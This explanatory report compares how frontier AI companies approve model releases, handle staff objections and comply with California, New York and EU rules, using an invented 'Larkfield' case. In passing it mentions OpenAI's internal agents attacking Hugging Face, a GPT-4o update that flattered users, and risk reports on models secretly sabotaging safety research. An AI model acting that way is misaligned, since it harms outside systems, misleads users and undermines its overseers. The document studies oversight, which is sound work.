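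Google requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable. Its three-sentence section on governance states that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", without listing them. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin". xAI gives even less information. It will proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and it does not say who decides this.

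Because Google and xAI are vague about who approves a release, outsiders can't check whether that person also depends on its commercial success, and they won't know whom to hold responsible if it goes wrong. The companies' own staff presumably know whom to approach with an objection. There are innocent reasons to be vague, since companies reorganise often and Google may use one body to approve a trial with a few trusted testers and another for a worldwide launch. But Meta named two offices without tying itself to particular people.

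### The decision that a model needs approval

An approver has less influence over releases if some models never have to reach them. Google requires its governance function to review a model before release only if it has reached one of the company's capability thresholds. A model below all of them automatically counts as an acceptable risk. Amazon's launch teams review the test results of every frontier model, but the testers must report to senior leadership only when a model exceeds a threshold.

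Suppose Larkfield had a rule like Google's, and its staff judged that Larkfield 3 fell just short of the threshold for helping to make pathogens. Nobody would have to ask the governance function whether the filter was strong enough, and the tester's results might never reach it. Her dispute would instead be with whoever interpreted the capability tests, and Google doesn't say who that is. Meta gives this judgement to the same two officers who approve releases, and OpenAI gives it to the SAG. Both arrangements at least make someone senior responsible for deciding that a model is not dangerous enough to need special treatment.

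Google's governance function can also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own model adds little danger. When Anthropic relies heavily on such an argument, its board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report, whereas Google requires no extra approval.

### Executives decide and boards oversee

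None of the five companies gives its board a vote on an individual release. Microsoft mentions independent internal audit and board oversight. Meta's board oversees "product and regulatory compliance", and Google sends revised versions of its framework to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". Amazon and xAI don't mention a board. Microsoft doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board, which it and OpenAI used to jointly review releases in the GPT-4 period.

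The reason may be the size of these companies. AI models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon launch many other products, and their directors could not study each one. A board can still order its executives to withdraw a model, but none of the five frameworks requires anyone to tell the directors about a dispute.

Some of the companies have other internal checks. Microsoft's auditors are independent of the teams they audit, and experts from outside the development team decide when to bring in external testers. Meta has an internal governance group that periodically reviews how the company manages risk. These groups could discover that a team had skipped a required test, but neither company gives them a role in judging whether the approver weighed the results sensibly.

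### Where an objection would go

None of the five explains what happens when an employee disagrees with a release. The closest provision is Microsoft's rule that the record of each capability evaluation must include "any concerns about the effectiveness or validity of the evaluation". Under this rule, a tester who thought the tests were too easy could expect her doubts to be recorded, but one who accepted the tests and still thought the company should wait could not. Google mentions "escalation procedures" but doesn't describe them.

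Meta promises to publish the results of tests in which people attack its models' safeguards. If the Larkfield tester worked there, her success rate would probably become public, but Meta would not have to publish her opinion that the company should wait. Meta is also developing a protocol that lets employees report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they prefer. All reports will eventually go to the internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an officer accused of approving a release improperly will receive the complaint. Anthropic avoids this problem by letting staff send complaints about the RSO to a board member.

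xAI has removed several protections from its framework. In its previous version, xAI (2025) let employees report breaches anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. It also had "risk owners", staff responsible for particular risks, who carried out periodic audits. The xAI framework of June 2026 keeps the risk owners but drops their audits, and it no longer mentions anonymous reports of breaches or protection from retaliation. Its only reference to staff raising concerns is the phrase "employee escalation", in a list of ways the company might learn of an incident.

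The June version also removes two numerical limits on release. The old version required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. An employee who saw a model answer 2 in 20 of the restricted questions could have reported a clear breach. xAI now promises to apply acceptance criteria with "appropriate safety margins" but gives no figures, so the same employee would be disputing a judgement. The June version does add a commitment to a complete risk assessment at least once a year, and it now covers the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale.

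### Internal use and public release

Among the five, Google has the most explicit approval rule for models that only its staff use. The rule depends on the type of risk. For misuse, such as a criminal getting help with a cyberattack, Google requires approval only for external releases, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with the danger from its own employees. For the risk that a model might undermine human control or greatly speed up AI research, "high-risk internal deployments" need the same approval as a public release. If the model has reached one of Google's higher thresholds, the approver must also see a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough for the proposed use.

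The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's internal agents is a good reason for the second rule.

The other companies are less precise:

- Meta lists internal deployment as one type of deployment, so the two officers' approval may be necessary for it. If continued development could itself contribute to a catastrophe, Meta will proceed only when the risk is "within acceptable levels".
- Microsoft starts testing during pre-training and promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't adequately reduce. It doesn't specify whether wide use by staff needs the executives' approval.
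- Amazon forbids public release without safeguards and has no approval rule for internal use.
- xAI used to review dangers such as a model evading oversight before "extensive rollout" to its staff. The current version requires acceptable risk before "the use of the model", but the only deadline it sets for the evaluations is before "wider deployment".

A company with a good approval rule may still apply it late. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing related to internal use. OpenAI indicated that the testers finished only after its staff had used the model broadly for a period.

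### How outsiders have graded the rules

The Future of Life Institute publishes the most recent comparison. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades. The comparison does not cover Microsoft or Amazon.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks |
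| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing, and the fourth is the company's legal structure. Authority over releases instead falls under "risk governance", one of four indicators behind the safety frameworks grade. The experts graded each area as a whole and chose their own weights for the indicators, so no published grade covers the approval rules alone.

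The experts criticised Google DeepMind for "a lack of clear decision-making authority" and Meta for giving its board no power over releases. They thought xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" because nobody had a defined authority to enforce them. The institute also recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG, which would give the advisory group a veto.

Ratings based only on the documents are harsher. SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed several companies in July 2025 and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the principle, and 100% if it had put the principle into practice in an exemplary way, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In December, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*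 applied 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to 12 frameworks. Anthropic again came first, with 34%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Governance was one of four dimensions in that study, so a low total doesn't necessarily mean that a company's approval rules are poor.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 policies without scoring them and lists accountability among their shared elements. METR knows these policies well but isn't fully independent of them. It introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its framework.

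### Why a good document may not mean good practice

These ratings go out of date quickly. At least five of the 12 policies in METR's December 2025 comparison have since changed, including Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence 27 days before xAI's current framework took effect, so the D it gave xAI's framework applies to an earlier version, which had anonymous reporting and numerical limits.

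A rating based on documents gives companies credit for what they write down. Google might have a strict committee that regularly delays releases, but it would still lose marks for not describing it. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, said that Google scored comparatively low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. Giving a company credit for an excellent procedure that it ignores is probably more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

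The institute's experts often found differences between policy and conduct where they could compare the two. They considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. They also found inconsistencies between policy and track record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Making the same comparison for approval rules would require knowing who approved a particular model and what advice they had received, and companies rarely publish either.

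Companies can answer a 35-question survey from the institute before it grades them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai completed it in 2026. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began, and neither did Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Mistral. The experts counted the answers as evidence, so a grade partly reflects a company's willingness to respond.

Raters also want companies to make specific commitments, but California law gives large developers a reason to keep them vague, because they can face penalties for failing to follow their own published frameworks. A promise to answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous questions is easier to break, and the breach is easier to prove, than a promise to keep risks acceptable. There is no public evidence that xAI dropped its figures for this reason.

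## Reporting channels and the laws behind them

An employee who cannot persuade the people approving a release can take her objection to one of the company's reporting channels. Large employers have long run hotlines and complaint procedures to catch fraud and harassment. OpenAI and Anthropic have extended theirs to cover AI safety, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to give some staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks. These channels are much better suited to an employee who can point to a broken rule than to one who thinks the company is making a mistake.

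### A report at Anthropic

Anthropic first published its policy on reporting noncompliance in December 2025. It revised the policy internally in February 2026 and published the new version, the *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy*, on 24 March. The policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic handles other wrongdoing under separate policies, which it had not made public when the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) published *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI is a non-profit that advises staff at AI companies and campaigns for better reporting channels.

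An employee may learn that a team left something out of a Risk Report but be unsure whether the RSP required it. The February version lets her ask informally, and Anthropic doesn't count such an inquiry as a report. That makes it easier to ask, but the company's duties to investigate and keep a record apply only to reports. If someone wrongly tells her the omission was allowed, the board may never hear about it.

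If she files a formal report, she can give her name or stay anonymous. The report goes by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who investigates it. In December 2025 the RSO was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. She can choose a different recipient instead, and Anthropic promises that the options will include an executive who does not report to the RSO.

Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, correcting any breaches it confirms, and documenting both the reports and the findings. Every quarter it updates the board on the reports it has received, whether or not it confirmed them. Without that rule, an RSO could keep a complaint from the directors by rejecting it. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public.

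The procedure is weakest when the complaint is about the RSO. Under the December version, according to AIWI, such a report went to Anthropic's president. Anthropic promises in the RSP that at least one recipient will be a board member, and this promise was already in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. The president, Daniela Amodei, meets that requirement because she is a director, but she is also an executive and the CEO's sister. The RSO and the CEO approve Risk Reports together, so an employee might well want to complain about both of them. Anthropic could keep its promise without sending the complaint to any director from outside management, and the RSP has no matching rule for complaints about the CEO.

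Staff can also go to the authorities, and the policy doesn't require them to use the internal channel first. Anthropic has separately promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

Employees can only report breaches they know about. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give everyone else with regular clearance a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. Two hundred readers is still a lot, but they may not include the employees who ran the tests.

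### OpenAI's two tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates "Misconduct" from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct means breaking a law or a company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include "inadequate mitigations" and gaps in the launch process, so an employee can raise one without accusing anyone of breaking a rule.

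OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It then assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved, and it normally updates the reporter within 30 days. OpenAI also reviews AI Safety Concerns, but it explicitly distinguishes this review from a formal investigation.

OpenAI prefers staff to settle safety concerns in ordinary discussion, but they can take a concern to the Compliance team at any time, by name or through an anonymous "Integrity Line". The team consults subject experts and tries to establish whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or conclude that the appropriate people were involved and leave the decision alone.

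The review therefore checks how OpenAI made a decision, and may never consider whether the decision was right. This is defensible, because compliance staff usually know less about a model than the people who tested it, and would soon have little time for anything else if they reopened every lost argument. But the review won't help if the CEO had all the facts, consulted everyone and still made a terrible choice. OpenAI asks staff who dislike an outcome to consider whether the decision was well-intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, OpenAI says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

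The division between the tracks is odd in one important case. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an AI Safety Concern, but counts an intentional violation of its AI policies as misconduct. A report that a team missed a test required by the framework would therefore get a review if the team forgot the test, but should get an investigation if the team skipped it on purpose. The person reporting it often won't know which happened, and an investigation is the process meant to find out.

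OpenAI promises that Compliance will track each concern, so an objection raised through this channel should leave some record. But OpenAI doesn't commit to showing the objection to the person who made the decision, or to requiring them to answer it.

Staff may report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The policy names Congress, several federal agencies and the California Attorney General's hotline. In its announcement of the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, which rules out most conversations with journalists. Staff in the European Union have slightly more freedom to go public. EU law may protect them if an authority has failed to act in time or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent.

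### When nobody has broken a rule

The Larkfield tester in the invented case got past the pathogen filter in 11 of 200 attempts. If Larkfield's framework required at least 200 attempts before a release and her manager had stopped her at 120, she could report a breach. An investigator could confirm it in an afternoon by counting the attempts, and under Anthropic's rules the board would hear about it within a quarter.

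In the original story, though, she makes all 200 attempts, and the CEO approves the release after reading her objection. She thinks a 5.5% failure rate is reckless for a filter that protects against pathogens, and she may be right. But if the framework sets no maximum for successful attacks, nobody has broken a rule.

Anthropic's noncompliance channel isn't meant for this complaint. The company also runs an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements. If a Risk Report were being prepared, she could also submit feedback on it. But the forum doesn't come with the noncompliance policy's promises of an investigation, documented findings and an update to the board.

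At OpenAI, she could file an AI Safety Concern. The Compliance team would find that the CEO had read her results and that his advisers had debated them. It could then close the matter because the proper people had made the decision, without anyone looking at the filter again. The CEO approved the release on 12 May for 18 May, so the review might not finish before then.

She would have a better chance of a formal investigation if she rewrote her objection as an accusation that Larkfield had breached a requirement for "adequate" safeguards. But that would turn a technical dispute into a case against her colleagues. The investigator would ask whether their reading of "adequate" was defensible rather than whether the filter works, which is what matters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's separate programme for differing professional opinions avoids this problem.

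### What outsiders make of the policies

OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about their whistleblowing policies than their competitors have. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs as of January 2026, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In a Future of Life Institute survey, published as *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and Z.ai preferred not to answer.

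The institute also scored the quality of eight developers' whistleblowing policies in *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Three got full marks for protecting staff who report breaches of safety frameworks and other safety commitments, and the other five got zero. Only two got any marks for protecting people who report that the company deceived regulators, outside testers or the public. These scores predate the current policies at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a company with a good policy could have lost marks for keeping it private.

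AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's earlier, three-page policy with a group of legal scholars and whistleblowing specialists. AIWI judged that the new version significantly or partially addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. One complaint about the old channel, also made in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, was that reports went through OpenAI's lawyers, who would have to defend the company if the matter went to court. The Compliance team now coordinates reports, but AIWI could not tell how independent that team is of the lawyers and executives.

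AIWI also praises the new deadlines for acknowledging and updating reports, but doesn't mention that they apply only to reports of misconduct. For an anonymous AI Safety Concern, OpenAI promises to tell the reporter when the review is over, but sets no deadline.

The most relevant remaining gap is that an employee who disagrees with the Compliance team's conclusion has no stated way to appeal directly to the SSC, whereas NASA gives dissenters a right of appeal. AIWI also warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court, because most American tech workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them at any time.

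For these reasons AIWI advises people to consult their own lawyer before raising a serious concern internally. It cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays people who report financial wrongdoing. About 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported inside their company, and so had 95% of those in the SEC's documented cases of retaliation. Because most whistleblowers start internally, most victims of retaliation would have started there even if internal reporting were no riskier. An employer can also hardly punish someone for going straight to the SEC if it doesn't know they did. The figures are a good reason to get advice early, but they don't show how often internal reporting leads to retaliation.

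### What three sets of rules require

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most powerful models.

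| Question | California: SB 53 | EU: Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered? | Developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that they develop, deploy or operate in New York; most duties apply only above $500 million |
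| What harm counts? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society; no number | Catastrophic risk, defined much as in California |
| Must the company describe its internal governance? | Yes, in its published framework | Yes, including who is responsible for each part of risk management | Yes, in its published framework |
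| Must it document why the risk is acceptable? | It must summarise its risk assessments, but need not justify accepting the risk | Yes, in detail | Much as in California |
| Must it offer anonymous internal reporting? | Yes, if it is a large developer | No, but the code treats working reporting channels as a good sign | No |
| Does it protect staff from retaliation? | Yes, for staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | The code encourages it; a separate EU directive requires it | No, but general state labour law may apply |
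| What goes to a regulator? | Summaries of risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | The full framework, a report on each model and serious incidents | Company disclosures and safety incidents |
| What is public? | The framework and a report on each new model | Summaries, where they help to manage the risk | The framework and other risk documents |

### California's anonymous channel

California's law is the only one of the three that itself requires a company to run an anonymous channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share it with that person.

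According to the California Legislature's digest of *SB 53*, an employee can use the channel to report either a violation of the law or "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The second ground doesn't require a violation, so the Larkfield tester could argue that the release is dangerous enough to qualify even if the CEO followed every rule. She has found that outsiders might get help making pathogens, one of the catastrophes the legislature had in mind. California therefore gives her a formal route for a disagreement, which Anthropic's noncompliance channel does not.

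How likely the catastrophe has to be is less clear. Larkfield's lawyers could argue that a leaky filter backed by account monitoring falls well short of a "substantial" danger. Smaller harms don't qualify at all. Suppose one of her colleagues wants to delay the release because Larkfield 3 reinforces the delusions of some distressed users. Even if he is right, the model would harm people one at a time, so no single incident would harm more than 50. He could not use the law's channel unless the release broke a rule.

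The channel is only for staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester who tries to get past a model's pathogen filters almost certainly qualifies. An engineer on a different team who reads her results and is alarmed by them may not, and a contractor may not either. AIWI notes that OpenAI doesn't restrict who can use its anonymous channel, and suggests that other companies do the same.

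The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the people it covers fairly strong protection against retaliation. An employee who sues has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons. If she wins, she can also recover her lawyers' fees. The bill improves on the main federal law for financial whistleblowers by protecting some internal reports. The Supreme Court has held that the federal law does not protect people who report only inside their company.

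SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. For Anthropic, that is the Frontier Compliance Framework, not the RSP, which the company calls its "voluntary safety policy". An employee who reports that the RSO ignored the RSP's rules on internal feedback is therefore reporting a breach of company policy, but not necessarily a violation of California law. Unless the same facts also show a breach of the Frontier Compliance Framework or point to a catastrophic danger, the employee may have to rely on Anthropic's own promise not to retaliate.

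The law entitles OpenAI's staff to more than the company's policy mentions. AIWI could not find any mention in the policy of monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, an annual notice of employees' rights or a separate path for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things, and the statutory duties apply regardless, but an employee who reads only the policy won't know about them.

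SB 53 requires much less detail about the release decision. A large developer's framework has to describe the company's internal governance practices and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, but the framework doesn't have to name the person who decides. The state learns about particular models mostly from the public report on each release and from filings to the California Office of Emergency Services. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes these filings, which include reports of critical safety incidents, normally due within 15 days of discovery.

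### Europe's reasons for proceeding

The EU's code focuses more on the release decision than on employees. Before a signatory puts a model on the European market, it normally sends a Model Report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The report must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. It must also describe how the company decided to proceed, including whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

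None of the three sets of rules requires a company to say more than this about how it reached its decision. A company could still comply with a paragraph that gave the CEO's reasons and left out the advisers who disagreed. The code specifically covers outside input but not internal opposition. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

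The code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, supporting that work and checking that it is done. They must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists possible signs of one, such as staff who can challenge decisions about risk, reporting channels that people actually use, and no retaliation against workers who inform the authorities. These are examples, so a company could lack one of them and still argue that its culture was healthy.

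OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act, but it has to show compliance in some other way. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive legally protects European staff, and since August 2026 it has explicitly covered reports of AI Act breaches. Companies with 50 or more workers must run internal reporting channels and keep a record of every report. The AI Office also has an online tool for anonymous reports. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so disagreement alone is not enough. But the AI Act's requirement that companies assess and mitigate systemic risks is vague enough that an employee could often argue that a reckless release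 broke it. OpenAI tells European staff in its policy that they are protected even when it is uncertain how the law applies.

### New York's revised act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it. She signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. They bring the act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will have to write, publish and follow a framework. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models* adds that developers will have to file disclosures with the state and report safety incidents. The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's. The act caps penalties at $1 million per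 violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's legislature did not copy California's anonymous channel or its whistleblower section. Staff in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects workers who tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protection is broader than that of California's AI law because the danger doesn't have to involve 50 casualties and the worker doesn't have to work in risk management. Larkfield's engineer who worries about distressed users would have a plausible claim under it. But it doesn't require his employer to give him an anonymous channel or tell the directors what he said.

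New York's requirements may grow, because the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to asking companies how they make risky decisions. It could plausibly require more detail about who approves a release.

### Federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would do more for dissenters than any of the state laws. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let foreigners steal AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The last category has no minimum number of victims and could cover a lawful release that an employee considers dangerous. The bill had not become law when AIWI assessed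 OpenAI's policy in late January 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Some federal programmes apply to AI companies indirectly. The Justice Department pays awards to people who report certain corporate crimes, and Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) points out that this gives staff a reason to go to prosecutors before their employer does. The department has also told its prosecutors to ask how companies assess and control the risks of the AI they use. But the awards are only for reporting crimes, so they usually wouldn't cover a report that a model was released unwisely.

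The state laws could also be overturned. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. New York still finished its amendments three months later, and in the summer of 2026 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date. If Congress overrode the state laws without passing the whistleblower bill, staff in California could lose their anonymous channel without a replacement.

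### Whether any law requires a record of dissent

SB 53, the EU code and the RAISE Act do not require a company to record that someone disagreed with a release. A developer could overrule half its safety staff and still file complete, accurate paperwork under all three without mentioning the disagreement. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but leaving out an internal disagreement would be misleading only in unusual circumstances, for example if the company had claimed that its experts were unanimous.

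An objection can still get into the record as a by-product of the reporting rules. If the Larkfield tester used California's anonymous channel and her concern qualified, the company would have to share it with the directors, along with its response. The directors could then learn of the 11 successful attacks, which the short version of Larkfield's record leaves out. But the law requires this only once a quarter, so they might not read her objection until July, after Larkfield 3 comes out on 18 May.

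## What release documents show about actual decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes publicly described objections to a release, though no law requires them to. They do this mostly in posts and risk reports about particular models and in system cards, which are published with a model and report its tests, risks and safeguards. In the best of these accounts, the company describes the objection, explains why it released the model anyway, and gives enough figures for an outsider to challenge its reasoning. The companies disclose much less about who made the decision.

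| Decision | Who approved it? | What disagreement is visible? | What happened to it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | "We", meaning OpenAI | Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The CEO and the RSO, under the policy then in force | 5 of 16 staff gave answers suggesting the model had reached a threshold or soon could | Anthropic questioned them again and ruled the threshold out |
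| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The CEO and the RSO, under the policy then in force | A minority of 18 staff gave similar answers | Anthropic published the answers without questioning anyone again |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | "We", meaning OpenAI | None in the posts before release | Not applicable |

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and soon published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

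OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before the release, and so had its A/B tests, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. But some of the expert testers who had talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no dedicated test for it. The company went ahead with the release because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

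The A/B tests were less independent of the training than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the model's resistance to sycophancy. The A/B tests then measured whether users liked the result. People often like flattery, so a model that had learned to flatter them would probably do well in both training and testing. The testers' complaint was vague, but it didn't depend on user approval.

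OpenAI doesn't say who decided to release the update. It could have been a product manager, a committee or the CEO. OpenAI also doesn't say how many testers had doubts or whether any of them asked for a delay. If they only reported a feeling and nobody recommended a delay, the release didn't override them.

OpenAI promised to change its launch reviews. It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block it. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It would also add new tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users who wanted to give feedback.

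These changes would help testers whose concerns are hard to measure, since OpenAI can no longer dismiss those concerns just because they are subjective. But OpenAI didn't promise to record who objected, or to require the person approving the launch to respond to them. Outsiders also can't tell how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI explained this decision because millions of people could see the failure within days.

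### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic has published disagreement about whether its models can do the work of its junior researchers. Under the safety policy in force until February 2026, a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research would cross a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

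Anthropic's standard tests had become too easy to show whether Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could do the job of an entry-level researcher. The company therefore surveyed 18 of its staff, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool. Half said the model had at least doubled their output. Two described it as close to a replacement for an entry-level researcher, though with significant limitations, and none thought it could do the whole job.

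The answers were less reassuring for Claude Opus 4.6, three months later. Anthropic asked 16 people whether the model, given better tools and supporting software, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three thought this was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic noticed that several of the five had given inconsistent answers elsewhere, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, and contacted them to clarify their views. According to the system card, all of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be such a replacement.

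On a charitable reading, Anthropic was correcting a misunderstanding. A busy engineer might take "drop-in replacement" to mean a tool that does most of what a junior colleague does. If someone says that a model can replace a researcher but can't be trusted with a week's work, a careful surveyor should ask what they mean. Anthropic also published the original answers, which it could have left out. And it had less reason to want a particular result than it might seem, because it had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Much of the extra work would happen whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

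The suspicious reading is that employees gave an inconvenient answer before a launch, then backed down when colleagues asked them why. The people running the survey could evidently identify who gave each answer. An engineer who is 60% sure of her answer might easily drop it in that conversation without being threatened, especially if the people asking know the policy better than she does.

There is no public evidence that any of the five felt pressured. But the follow-up was flawed even if none did, because Anthropic describes contacting only people who had answered yes. Suppose 4 of the 16 misread the question, and two of them answered yes by mistake and two answered no. Questioning only the people who said yes would correct the mistaken yes answers but not the mistaken no answers, so the number of people recorded as thinking the model has crossed the threshold could only go down. Anthropic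 could have avoided this by also questioning some of the other 11, or by having someone with no part in the launch do the questioning.

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, it surveyed 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model an even chance of becoming one after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic said it suspected these numbers would fall if it asked respondents to clarify their answers, as they had for the previous model, but it hadn't done so this time. It published the raw answers along with its doubts about them, which is probably the better way to report a minority view.

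### Reviewers who disagreed in print

Anthropic's sabotage risk reports contain its most detailed published disagreements. These reports assess whether a model might act against its developers' intentions in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by secretly weakening safety research. Anthropic published a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 in October 2025, with two reviews. One was by an internal team that looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments, and the other was by METR. Both reviewers accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning.

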